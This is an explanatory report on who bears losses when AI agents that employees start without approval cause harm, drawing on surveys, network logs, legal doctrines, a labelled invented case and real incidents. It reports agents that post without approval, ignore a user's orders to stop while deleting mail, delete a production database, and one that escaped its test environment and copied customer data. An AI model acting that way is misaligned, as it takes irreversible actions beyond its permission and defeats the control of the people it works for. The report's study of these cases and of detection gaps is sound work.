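# Who answers for harm done by AI agents that employees launch on their own

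## Agents started without approval, and the parties who may have to answer

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model and tools such as email, files and databases to carry out a task in several steps. Employees can now start one at work in a few minutes, and some do so without asking their employer, though how many is hard to measure. When such an agent leaks data, makes a false statement or agrees to a bad deal, somebody loses money, and the employer, the employee, the software vendor, an insurer and the victim may each have grounds to argue that someone else should bear the loss.

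Starting AI agents without approval grew out of an older practice, shadow IT. Shadow IT is hardware, software or online services that staff use for work without the IT department's approval or knowledge, such as a personal file-sharing account or a home-made database that only one department knows about. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) describe it as old and mostly well-intentioned, since people adopt tools to get their work done. Shadow AI is any AI tool that staff use in the same way, including chatbots that only answer questions. CMS's *Shadow AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for businesses, gives drafting documents, analysing data and summarising information as examples, all of them simpler uses of this kind. A shadow agent is an AI agent that an employee starts for work without the employer's approval.

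Other writers use the words more loosely. In *Mitigating the risks of 'shadow AI'*, an International Bar Association article, Hodge (2025) applies "shadow AI" to generative tools that a company has not approved, often because it doesn't know they exist. In *How can IT leaders tackle shadow agentic AI threats*, Ward (2026) treats agents as a later and more dangerous wave because they can query databases and change production records without anyone watching.

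### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

Canale and Soulis distinguish chatbots, which answer, from agents, which act. An agent works in a loop. A person types a goal, and the program passes it to a language model. The model returns text that names an action, such as searching the mailbox for the word "overdue". The program runs the search and feeds the result back to the model, which names another action, and the loop repeats until the model stops returning actions. Canale and Soulis count a program as an agent if it calls a model, runs this kind of loop and has tools that act on its surroundings. Their definition covers both a commercial product and a script of a few dozen lines that an analyst wrote in an afternoon.

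Suppose a sales office has forty unpaid invoices. A chatbot can write a reminder letter, which somebody then reads, correcting the customer's name before sending it. An agent can look up the invoices, find the addresses, write forty letters and send them all, so there may be nobody to catch a mistake before it hurts someone outside the company.

Products differ in whether they ask users to approve an agent's actions. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the reporter could read the exact message before clicking "Allow" to send it. This is a safeguard, but a weak one if requests come often. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two staff members of the US standards agency, warns that frequent approval requests train people to click by reflex to keep work moving. Someone who sets a task to run overnight isn't there to click, so the agent must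 either wait or rely on permission it already has.

### How an employee starts one

An employee can install an agent on a work laptop without approval. The agent then runs with the rights of whoever is logged in, so it can open the same files and run the same commands as that person. Canale and Soulis point out that an agent may also install packages, write scripts and schedule tasks on its own. Nobody has approved these either, and the agent can leave them behind on the laptop.

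The other way is to sign up online. OpenAI's agents, which it calls dots, show how easy this now is. According to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch notice, each dot has its own cloud computer, can work around the clock and connects to more than 4,000 apps. OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December 2026, advertising them in *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* for use both at home and at work. Because an agent like this runs in the cloud, the employer's laptop may hold no trace of it.

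An online agent is of little use until it can get into the employee's accounts, usually through a grant under the OAuth technical standard. The user gives this permission by clicking "Allow", and it lets one online service act inside the user's account on another until someone revokes it. According to TechRadar, a ChatGPT user opens the settings, chooses "Apps" and searches for Gmail or Outlook. A consent prompt then appears, which Microsoft says lists the permissions the app wants and gives information about its publisher. One common permission, as worded in Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application*, is to "Send mail as a user". After the user consents, Microsoft records the consent and does not ask again at later sign-ins.

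An app with this type of grant can reach only what the user can reach. A junior clerk's access may be modest, but a sales representative's may well cover every customer the firm has. Some employees skip the grant and give the agent their password, which NIST says has quickly become common.

The wording of the task matters a good deal. On a help page, OpenAI advises against open-ended instructions such as "Check my email and handle everything."

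Whether an employee can connect an outside app to company data depends on settings that the employer controls. By default, Google Workspace lets staff sign in to any outside app, and Google states that such apps can then request unrestricted Google data for that user. Microsoft's default for new customers is much tighter. According to its *Manage app consent policies*, ordinary users cannot let most outside apps read their mail, files or calendars without an administrator's approval. A few familiar mail programs, such as Apple Mail and Thunderbird, are exempt.

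Microsoft adopted that position in stages. It announced the restriction on mail and Teams content for late 2025 in *Upcoming Secure by Default Settings Changes for Exchange and Teams APIs* (2025), then widened it from June 2026 in *Upcoming secure-by-default changes for Exchange APIs* (2026). Neither change affected existing consents, so an agent that an employee connected earlier can keep working, while administrators may believe they have closed the gap.

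### Why the IT department may notice nothing

The agent acts through the employee's own account, so its emails leave from the employee's address and the customer database logs the employee's name. NIST says that a local agent with a user's access can impersonate the user, which weakens non-repudiation, the ability to prove afterwards who did something. The problem has no settled fix. In a February draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) were still asking the public how an organisation should identify agents and tie their actions to a human who authorised them.

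The usual ways of finding unapproved agents don't help much. Network logs show an encrypted connection, often to a content delivery service that also carries unrelated websites, and they miss laptops outside the office network. Software inventories list installed products, so they miss a short script that has no installer. Canale and Soulis explain that watching for suspicious behaviour also works poorly, because an agent that calls an AI model over the internet and runs commands looks, at the process level, like any script that calls some other service and runs commands.

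The researchers tested this on one Windows workstation with 12 synthetic agents and 9 harmless workloads. Two simple rules based on behaviour flagged every harmless look-alike. The researchers' own detector, which also checks which outside service a program is talking to, flagged none of the look-alikes and found every agent in most runs. But when an agent connected only now and then, a scan caught it about one time in three. Because the test was small, was run by the tool's own developers and left out agents that run entirely in the cloud, it is better evidence of where detection fails than of how often.

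Shadow agents can leave a record that the firm can check. Google gives administrators a list of every app that has accessed the firm's data, with the number of users and the services each app requested. Details typically appear 24 to 48 hours after an employee authorises the app. That is too late to stop a task that runs the same night, but an administrator who looks a week later can find the record. Many firms may not look. In interviews for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026), managers at 27 Australian infrastructure organisations reported no shadow agents. Their organisations may have had none, or may have been unable to see them.

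### Tool, launch and act

"Unapproved" can describe the tool, the launch or the act. The tool is the product. The launch is one employee's decision to start that product with certain access and for a certain job. The act is a single thing the agent then does, such as sending an email or offering a price. If the tool or the launch lacks approval, the agent is a shadow agent. An agent with approval for both can still do something nobody approved, as when a firm's official billing agent offers a discount above the firm's limit. A shadow agent may also do things the firm would have been glad to do, such as sending polite reminders.

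In practice, it can be hard to tell whether an agent was approved. One of the managers whom Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed described staff using approved technology, and data they were entitled to see, in ways the organisation had never assessed. In the terms used here, that is an approved tool with a doubtful launch. Other managers complained that vendors were switching on AI features in software the organisation already had. OpenAI enables dots by default on ChatGPT Enterprise, so a company that bought a chatbot for its staff may now have given them agents, and it isn't obvious that anyone at the company approved those. Even the employees may not know they have AI. Sharon Klein, a lawyer whom Hodge quotes, points out that it can arrive through freeware or a routine software update that people accept without reading the terms.

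### The case of Dana

The following example is invented, including the firm, the people and the figures.

Dana is a sales representative at a distributor with 500 employees. The distributor has a written policy that bans unapproved AI tools, but nobody in IT has changed the settings that let staff connect outside apps to their accounts. Dana signs up for an online agent, clicks "Allow" to connect it to the work mailbox and the customer database, tells it to chase unpaid invoices overnight, and goes home. Dana wants the invoices paid and doesn't intend to harm anyone.

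By morning the agent has sent a batch of reminders. It has also done three other things:

| What the agent did | Who loses first | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Wrongly told several customers that another customer is insolvent | The customer it named | $200,000 |
| (b) Attached a file containing the personal data of 2,000 people | The people in the file, who bring claims | $80,000 |
| (c) Offered a buyer a 30% discount that Dana had no permission to give, which the buyer accepted | The distributor if the deal stands, the buyer if it doesn't | $20,000 |
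| Total | | $300,000 |

The tool, the launch and each of the three acts lacked approval. The acts would have lacked it even if the IT department had installed the agent.

Five parties might bear some of the $300,000 loss. The distributor's name was on every email, and it probably has the money. Dana broke the policy and launched the agent, but could hardly pay that much out of a salary. The vendor made the software that produced the factual errors. The distributor's insurer may cover losses of this kind or exclude them. The victims bear whatever losses they cannot recover from the others. The agent cannot pay because it owns nothing.

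The party that pays the victim may not bear the final loss. It may have an indemnity, which is someone else's duty under a contract or statute to reimburse it. The distributor could pay the customer and then seek reimbursement from its insurer, the vendor or Dana.

Disputes over unapproved agents often involve vicarious liability or direct negligence. Vicarious liability, which American courts call *respondeat superior*, makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong even when the employer is not at fault. It applies only where the wrong has a close enough tie to the job. Direct negligence is the employer's own failure to take reasonable care, for example in supervising staff or securing systems. A claimant might ask why a firm whose policy banned unapproved agents didn't block them in its settings.

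Contractual authority, the power to bind a firm to a deal, matters mainly for the discount. A firm can confer that power deliberately, or it can create apparent authority by leading an outsider to reasonably believe that someone has the power. The leaked file also involves data protection law, which puts duties on the organisation itself. CMS writes that under UK and EU rules, a firm stays responsible for how personal data are processed even when an employee used an unauthorised tool.

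The evidence on who bears such losses comes from surveys, network records, incident reports, the history of earlier unapproved technology, court decisions, statutes, economic theory, and companies' own rules and contracts. The sections below weigh these separately because counting agents and deciding who owes money for a loss require different kinds of evidence.

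## What surveys and network records show about unapproved use

Estimates of how much unapproved AI employees use come from surveys and from the logs of companies that monitor network traffic. Security and software companies paid for most of the surveys. One of the newest is Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), which AvePoint, a seller of data-governance software, commissioned and published in June. It covered 750 enterprise leaders responsible for information management, data security or AI. The survey found that 17.6% of their organisations could not tell whether employees were using unsanctioned AI tools, up from 6.3% in 2025. For AI agents, the share was 21.1%.

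These figures measure what managers don't know, so an organisation in the 21.1% might have no unapproved agents, while one that had found fifty would not be counted. The rise since 2025 could come from wider use, or from managers becoming more realistic about what they can see. Managers' confidence is also a poor guide. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* reports from the same survey that 82.7% of the leaders were very or extremely confident that they could prevent unauthorised access to data through AI, yet 72% of the "very confident" group had had an incident of that kind in the past year.

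### What employees admit

Surveys of employees give figures for unapproved use ranging from about a fifth to 71%. Microsoft and Okta published results from surveys they sponsored, in *Rise in 'Shadow AI' tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* and *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) respectively. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) describes a survey for PagerDuty, which sells software for running IT operations. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) reports a survey by the security firm BlackFog, and HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports one by the computer maker Lenovo. The largest survey, the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries.

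| Sponsor | Who answered | When | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2,003 UK employees | October 2025 | Have used unapproved consumer AI tools at work | 71% |
| PagerDuty | 1,250 office staff outside IT, in four countries, at firms with revenue of at least $500 million | April 2026 | Have used AI at work while believing that company policy did not permit it | 66% |
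| Okta | 492 knowledge workers in seven countries | March 2026 | Have ever used an AI tool for work without explicit approval | 52% |
| BlackFog | 2,000 UK and US employees at firms with over 500 staff | Published January 2026 | Connect unapproved AI tools to other work systems | 51% |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Workers who use AI, in 47 countries | November 2024 to January 2025 | Have used AI in ways that contravene policies or guidelines | 44% |
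| Lenovo | 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries, at firms with at least 1,000 staff | December 2025 to January 2026 | Use AI outside the oversight of IT | 20% to 33% |

The figures differ partly because some count anyone who has ever used unapproved tools and others count only regular users. Okta's 52% falls to 24% when it counts only people who use unapproved tools regularly. The Melbourne figure falls from 44% to 31% without the people who answered "rarely". Microsoft reports that 71% of UK employees have used unapproved tools and that 51% "continue to do so every week", but doesn't make clear whether that is 51% of all employees or of the 71%. If it is 51% of the 71%, weekly users are 36% of employees. Janke's 66% is also ambiguous, because the article first gives it as a share of office professionals and later as a share of workers who have used AI.

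The wording of the question matters at least as much, as the Okta and Melbourne surveys show. Okta asked workers whether they had ever done any of their work with an AI tool that IT or security staff had not explicitly approved. The Melbourne researchers asked how often workers had used AI in ways that broke policies or guidelines. An employee at a firm with no AI policy who once pasted a paragraph into ChatGPT to fix the grammar would answer yes to Okta, because nobody had approved the tool, and "never" to the Melbourne question, because there was no policy to break. In the Melbourne survey, 41% of workers said that their organisation had no policy or guidance on generative AI, and another 19% didn't know. Someone who had only put a client's contract into the company's approved chatbot, against its guidelines, would answer no to Okta but would have a breach to report to the Melbourne researchers.

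Dana, who connected an agent to the customer database despite a written ban, would answer yes to both questions. So would a colleague who broke the same ban once to shorten an email. Each would count as one person in the total.

The percentages also apply to different groups. Okta recruited only people who had worked with AI in the previous three months. The Melbourne figure of 44% covers only employees who use AI, and 27% of employees in that survey never use it intentionally. So about 32% of all workers have ever broken a policy on AI, and about 23% do so at least sometimes. Both figures fall within Lenovo's range of a fifth to a third. The surveys disagree less than their headline figures suggest, and several would be consistent with about a quarter of staff regularly using AI without approval.

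Country averages call for more caution. Okta found unapproved use among 67% of American workers and 31% of French ones, and took this as a sign that French executives have better reason for their confidence. But only 10% of its respondents came from France. If the workers had the same mix of countries as the whole sample, about 50 of them were French, and the true French share could be anywhere from 18% to 44% because of sampling error alone.

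Other errors make the figures too low. The Melbourne survey was anonymous, but its researchers warn that people may still have under-reported conduct that looks bad. In the same survey, 61% of employees who use AI said they had at some point avoided revealing it at work, and people who hide a tool from their manager may also hide it from a polling firm.

Most of the sponsors also sell a remedy. Okta's first recommendation is to look for hidden AI with tools such as its own Shadow AI Agent Discovery. Microsoft UK's chief executive said of the 71% figure that "only enterprise-grade AI delivers the functionality that employees want", and Microsoft sells enterprise-grade AI. The answers may still be accurate, but a sponsor with a commercial interest has a reason to ask a broad question and put the "ever" figure in the headline. The University of Melbourne has less to gain commercially, though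 its partner KPMG sells advice on AI. None of the figures here comes from a national statistics office, which would have drawn a sample to represent the whole workforce.

### The few figures about agents

Nearly all of these surveys count AI tools of any kind. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues list uses of shadow AI from earlier studies, mainly drafting, coding, data analysis, customer communication and similar office work, most of which a chatbot can do. Okta did ask about agents, and 68% of the workers it surveyed said they used them, compared with 62% for chatbots. But it defined agents broadly. In a question to executives, its examples of autonomous systems included Microsoft Copilot and GitHub Copilot, which many people use only to draft text or suggest code.

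Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse*, a security report of early 2026, says that 29% of employees have turned to unsanctioned AI agents for work. A footnote in Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI Agents* (2026) traces the number to a July 2025 survey of more than 1,700 data security professionals, not a sample of employees. Neither document gives the wording of the question, so the 29% may be security staff's average guess about their colleagues. Microsoft's *Unifying Data Protection and AI Innovation* (2026), from the same round of research, includes estimates of this kind. In it, security decision-makers estimate that 58% of employees use personal credentials for generative AI at work. Security staff often cannot see the activity they are estimating.

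BlackFog's 51% comes closer to what Dana did, because connecting an unapproved tool to a work system can give an agent access to that system. Still, the connected tool might be a meeting transcriber or a writing assistant that never acts by itself.

Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body for cloud security, announced that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents" in their IT systems. Its article on the survey, *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), reports more narrowly that in the past year 82% of organisations had discovered at least one AI agent or workflow that their security or IT staff had not known about. One forgotten automation in a company of 10,000 people would count, and it is no longer unknown once discovered. The finding also doesn't identify who started the agent, which could have been an employee acting alone, a software vendor or another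 team in IT. Token Security, a security vendor, commissioned the survey, and according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, 418 IT and security professionals answered it online in January 2026. Salivio (2026), in *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds*, adds that 41% had made such a discovery more than once. In the same survey, 68% of respondents claimed good visibility of their agents, so some of them must also have reported discovering an unknown one.

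All of this fieldwork also predates the products now on sale. OpenAI opened its dots to ordinary paying subscribers in December 2026, eight months after the latest fieldwork here that has a date.

In several of these surveys, managers also answered questions about AI incidents, and some organisations in the Token Security survey reported losing money. None of the surveys records how much each firm lost, whether an employee had started the agent without approval, or who paid in the end, so they measure exposure but can't show harm or liability.

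### What the logs record

Network logs record what people did, so they do not depend on people answering candidly. The security company Netskope (2026) analysed traffic from a subset of its customers between June 2025 and July 2026. It classifies AI use by account, so someone who signs in to ChatGPT with a private email address counts as using a personal app. At the end of the period, 56% of AI users used only applications that their organisation managed, 30% used only personal ones, and 14% used both, so 44% used personal apps at least some of the time.

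Netskope's previous report, which covers the 13 months to October 2025, found that this share fell from 78% to 47% as employers bought company accounts. The newer report finds that the decline ended around March 2026 and has reversed slightly since. Netskope concludes that shadow AI will persist, and that employers have chosen to limit personal apps without moving everyone off them. If so, employers know about and tolerate some of the use counted in the 44%.

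These shares are hard to convert into a share of the workforce because Netskope's two reports differ on how many staff use AI. In the newer report, 59% of staff at the median organisation use AI apps each week, and 44% of 59% is about 26%, close to what the surveys suggest for regular use. In the earlier report, only 15% of staff use AI each month, and 47% of 15% is about 7%, so the estimate changes almost fourfold depending on which report is used. Growth alone can't explain the gap, because the newer report gives weekly use of 34% in the summer of 2025, while the earlier one gives monthly use of 15% that autumn. Netskope must have changed either the apps it counts or the customers in its sample.

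Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026), which uses data from LayerX, a security company that Akamai recently bought, reports that 18% of employees write AI prompts in a given week. Its figures on personal accounts are shares of conversations, whereas Netskope's are shares of people. It found that 47% of AI conversations took place under personal identities and that 14.4% of those under a company email address ran on personal subscriptions, so about 55% of all the conversations were outside a company licence. Akamai also found AI browser extensions on the machines of 9.5% to 17.7% of users, depending on the size of the firm, and nearly three-quarters of those extensions requested high or critical permissions. The report doesn't separate employer-approved extensions from the rest.

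Neither company counts unapproved agents. Netskope reports that 75% of organisations now use Anthropic's Claude Code and 58% use OpenAI's Codex, coding agents that write and run software. Both shares were under 1% a year earlier. A handful of programmers may be enough to put an organisation in those totals, and Netskope does not separate approved from unapproved use. It also reports that users of the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside data and tools, increased by 250% in ten weeks. That figure covers only connections to servers on the internet, so it excludes agents that reach files through a connection on the employee's own laptop.

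Both sets of logs come from companies that bought monitoring, which probably control AI more tightly than other companies do. The logs also miss work on personal devices. Security decision-makers in Microsoft's survey believed 57% of employees used personal devices for generative AI at work. Agents that work through ordinary accounts are also hard to identify in the logs. If Dana signed up from the office, a network log might show a visit to the vendor's website, but the overnight emails would never cross the office network, and the mail provider would record them under Dana's name. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a separate survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly tell an agent's activity from a person's.

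A count of the OAuth grants that staff at a few hundred firms had given to agents would be a much better measure of how many shadow agents have access to company data. Neither Netskope nor Akamai reports such a count.

### The reasons employees give

Convenience was the most common reason for using unapproved tools in most of the surveys that asked. Among Okta's users of unapproved tools, 80% said that it was easier to use their own accounts, 57% that the approval process was too slow or difficult, and 49% that the approved tools did not meet their needs. In Microsoft's UK survey, 41% used the tools they knew from home, and 28% said that their company offered no approved option. Lawrence's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* reports an IBM survey of 1,000 American office workers in which nearly 40% preferred outside tools for their features. BlackFog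 found that 60% thought the security risk worth taking to work faster or meet a deadline. These surveys don't show whether better approved tools would draw these people back, since people don't always do what they tell a pollster they would.

It is harder to tell how many employees don't know the rules. Only 6% of Okta's group said they hadn't known they needed approval. But 56% of the AI users in the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed, and 29% of the workers in PagerDuty's survey who use AI gave uncertainty about permission as a reason for hiding their use. These answers are compatible if many employees suspect that a rule exists and prefer not to ask. In PagerDuty's survey, 39% said they would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk hearing that it's not allowed.

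*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study by researchers with no product to sell, describes how blind and low-vision software professionals use generative AI. Eight of them worked for companies that disallowed it, and some of the eight used it in secret. The tools did more than save them time. One participant explained that in a meeting they could not press a series of buttons to find a chat message while colleagues waited. The group is too small and unusual to show how common such reasons are, but a survey with a fixed list of answers would probably have recorded this reason as convenience.

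Many employees also believe their workplace tolerates what they do. In Okta's survey, 78% of those using unapproved tools said their team already used them and considered it normal. Presidents and C-level executives were the least cautious in BlackFog's results: 69% put speed ahead of privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff. One of the software professionals, to whom other employees sometimes report, had "turned a blind eye" to AI use a few times and expected to continue. Such tolerance could matter in a lawsuit. Dana's employer has a written ban, but if Dana's manager knew about the agent and let it run, the distributor would find it harder to argue that it had never accepted the risk.

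## What reported incidents show about the harm

Incident reports describe the harm that surveys leave out, sometimes hour by hour. But there are few of them, and some of the best known involve tools that the employer had built. The case closest to Dana's is a data theft that Vercel, which hosts other firms' websites and apps, disclosed in April 2026.

### The Vercel breach

In June 2025 Context.ai, a small AI company, released its AI Office Suite, a consumer product whose AI agents helped people build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. One feature let the agents act in a user's other online accounts. In *Security Update* (2026), Context.ai wrote that at least one Vercel employee appeared to have signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel itself was not a customer. The employee probably signed up between the launch and March 2026, when Context.ai closed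 the product, but nobody has published the date.

A grant like this gives the outside service a token, a string of characters that works much like a key to the account. Context.ai held one for the Vercel employee's Google account and others for the rest of its users. Anyone who broke into Context.ai could copy the tokens without touching the users' computers.

Somebody broke in, probably through a Context.ai employee. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security company Hudson Rock found searches for Roblox cheats in its logs of the employee's activity. The employee's computer was infected with Lumma Stealer, a program that steals saved logins. The Record's *Cloud platform Vercel says company breached through third-party AI tool* dates the infection to 17 February 2026. The stolen logins included Context.ai's support account. Hudson Rock treats the infection as a possible cause of the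 later theft, but Context.ai's statement doesn't mention it.

In March, Context.ai found an intruder in the Amazon cloud environment where it ran the product. It hired the forensic firm CrowdStrike, notified one customer it thought was affected, and shut down the environment. By then the intruder had probably copied the tokens of some consumer users. Context.ai learned this only in April, partly through information from Vercel, one of the victims, and then began notifying everyone else affected.

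Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into the company's internal systems. These held customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs and often include database passwords and signing keys. The attacker listed and decrypted variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive". Vercel stores variables marked that way so that nobody can read them back, and it found no evidence that the attacker had read any of them.

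Vercel disclosed the incident on 19 April. The same day, a hacker claimed to have its internal databases, and a seller using the name of the criminal group ShinyHunters asked $2 million for the data. The group denied involvement. Vercel told a "limited subset" of customers to replace their credentials immediately, and within days it found a small number of additional compromised accounts. It closed the incident on 16 October without giving the total number of compromised accounts in its bulletin.

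### Who was at fault, and who paid

Vercel traced the incident to a breach at Context.ai. Context.ai acknowledged that the intruder had probably taken tokens, but said Vercel's settings "appear to have allowed" an employee to grant broad access. Both accounts can be right, because Google Workspace lets employees connect outside apps unless the employer changes the default.

Several parties could have stopped the theft, so a court dividing the loss could find some fault with nearly all of them. Context.ai could have protected the tokens better. The employee could have refused "Allow All" or signed up with a private account. Vercel could have blocked the app, and it could have made every customer's variables unreadable unless the customer chose otherwise. Vercel has since made "sensitive" the default for new variables, according to The Hacker News, which suggests that the old default contributed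 to the problem. Even the customers could have marked their passwords as sensitive.

No lawsuit over the Vercel breach, and no payment to a customer, appears to have become public by early December 2026, so no court seems to have had the chance to decide who is responsible. TechRepublic's *Vercel Confirms Major Security Incident as Hacker Claims $2M Ransom Demand* reports that the hacker claimed to have discussed a ransom with Vercel, which Vercel had not confirmed. The sale listing later disappeared, and PiunikaWeb (2026) noted that there was still no evidence of a payment.

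The most visible harm to customers was the work of replacing exposed credentials, which each affected firm had to do. The OECD's *Vercel Breach via Compromised AI Tool Exposes Crypto Projects to Security Risks* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, reports that cryptocurrency developers were among those who did so. A few days of an engineer's time may be too little for any one firm to sue over, even when the total across firms is large.

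It is unclear whether this was a shadow agent. *Game Over For Trust*, from the research firm Forrester, used the heading "Shadow IT meets shadow AI", but neither Vercel nor Context.ai used the label in its statement, and Vercel has not said whether it had a rule against such tools. Another Forrester post, *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach*, argues that the attackers exploited "a definition gap", since a product that one employee signs up for doesn't look like a supplier. Vercel had no contract with Context.ai, so the sign-up probably lacked approval, but that is an inference.

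It is also unclear whether an agent did anything wrong. The harm came from a thief who used the permission that the agent needed. Jaime Blasco, chief technology officer of Nudge Security, told The Hacker News that the attack required no new AI technique, and blamed the broad permissions that small software companies hold on behalf of their users. A poorly secured calendar app could have exposed Vercel in much the same way. An agent increases the risk because it needs access to all of someone's mail, files and calendar to work across them.

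The danger from granting an agent access also continues after the task ends. Even if Dana's agent had sent forty reminders without error and Dana had then forgotten about it, a thief could still have stolen the distributor's customer list from the vendor months later.

### Agents that did what nobody had approved

In March 2026 The Information, which had seen internal messages and an incident report, described an incident involving an in-house AI agent at Meta. An employee had asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a software engineer used the agent to analyse it. The agent then posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval, and a colleague followed the advice, which was wrong. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* says that for nearly two hours, employees without authorisation could access sensitive company and user data.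 Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest level, and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

The tool was approved and, as far as the reports show, so was its launch, but the agent posted without approval. Meta's spokespeople still put little blame on the agent. *Meta AI agent's instruction causes large sensitive data leak to employees* (Down, 2026) reports that one stressed that a human could also give wrong advice. *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes another, who told The Verge that the agent had only answered a question, that a footer marked the answer as automated, and that the engineer who acted on it should have checked.

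Other firms are likely to try the same defence, that the software only gave advice and a person chose to follow it. It has some force in Meta's case, because the reader was an engineer and could see the label. It would help Dana's distributor much less, because the customers who read that another customer was insolvent had received an ordinary email from Dana's address, with nothing to warn them that no person had written it.

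Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, was harmed by an agent she had started herself. In February 2026 she connected her email inbox to OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent that some companies forbid their staff to use, and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages without asking her and ignored her commands to stop. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she had to end the program on the Mac mini running it.

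Yue attributed the failure to the size of her inbox, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task fills that space, the agent's software compresses the earlier text, and her instruction was lost in the process. The cause isn't certain, because she had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and wasn't sure she had found them all. But the software can drop any instruction typed to an agent, whereas an account permission that excluded deletion would still have applied. If Dana had told the agent never to offer a discount, that rule could have disappeared overnight too.

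Yue publicly took responsibility for the error and, according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*, called it a "rookie mistake". Nobody outside Meta is reported to have lost anything. The reports don't make clear whether the inbox held work mail. If it was private, the incident did not involve a shadow agent, though articles about agents at work often mention it.

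In April 2026 a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live data its service ran on. Nobody would approve that deletion, whether or not the company had approved the tool or the launch. Customers can see that a service has stopped, but they depend on the company to tell them whether the cause was an agent or an engineer who typed the wrong command.

### Tracing the harm to an agent

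A case from October 2026 shows how hard it can be for an agent's victim to know whom to blame. WorkOS, which sells login software to other businesses, had left an internal sales tool reachable from the internet. An outside intruder found it, got in with a weak password, and on 30 October copied records in bulk, including customers' names, email addresses and phone numbers, and excerpts from sales calls. WorkOS says in its *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) that the intruder was an AI agent that a security researcher had been testing and that had escaped its test environment.

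WorkOS had the logs, but it learned the source only because the researcher read its first notice and came forward. A forensics firm then matched the researcher's evidence against the logs. Until then, WorkOS had no one to bring a claim against. WorkOS doesn't say who employed the researcher or whether anyone had approved the tests, so the case isn't a confirmed example of a shadow agent.

The company also listed four failings of its own, including that its monitoring had missed the first access on 25 October, and wrote that proper controls would have limited or prevented the incident. These admissions would strongly support the researcher's legal defence.

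| Incident | Who was hurt | Who answered publicly | How outsiders learned the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox, February 2026 | Yue | Yue | Her own posts on X |
| Meta, March 2026 | Meta, and possibly people whose data its staff could see | Meta's spokespeople | Internal documents that reached a reporter |
| Vercel, April 2026 | Customers whose credentials the thief read, and Vercel | Vercel and Context.ai | The two companies' statements |
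| WorkOS, October 2026 | WorkOS and its customers | WorkOS | The researcher's admission |

None of these accounts mentions a payment to a victim or a court judgment. In each case, outsiders could connect the harm to an AI tool only because someone with inside knowledge disclosed it.

The customer whom Dana's agent called insolvent has an email from the distributor and can sue without knowing whether Dana or the agent wrote it. But if the distributor wants the vendor to reimburse it, it must show that the vendor's agent wrote the sentence and Dana didn't. That is hard to show from the mail system, which recorded both the agent's messages and Dana's under her name.

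### Gaps in the record

Two public databases, the OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database, collect incidents like these. They are useful for finding cases but poor for counting them. The OECD labels its summaries as AI-generated, and some contain errors. The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", although The Information described an in-house tool that resembled OpenClaw. On the Yue case, the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database reports that it attempted to delete them. The AI Incident Database also did not add the case, which happened in February, until June, so a count made in spring would have missed it.

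The categories are a bigger problem than the errors. The OECD's monitor classed the Vercel breach as an AI incident because an AI tool was the way in, even though a human thief did the damage. Another entry, *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), describes Meta's own test in August 2026, in which one of its models reached another company's computer system and did no damage. The reasons given for such entries concern what the AI did and what harm followed. They don't separate an employee who broke a rule from a company whose official tool failed, so adding up the entries wouldn't give the number of shadow agents that harmed someone.

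Early accounts also change. The security company Trend Micro first dated the start of the Vercel intrusion to around June 2024, then later moved it to about February 2026. Vercel wrote that the compromise of Context.ai's app might affect hundreds of users across many organisations, which PiunikaWeb reported as hundreds of organisations. On 4 November, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) grouped WorkOS with companies that hackers had attacked. Two days later WorkOS announced that there had been no malicious intruder. A lawyer or insurer who relied on the first week's coverage would have had the wrong start date for the Vercel intrusion and the wrong culprit for the WorkOS incident.

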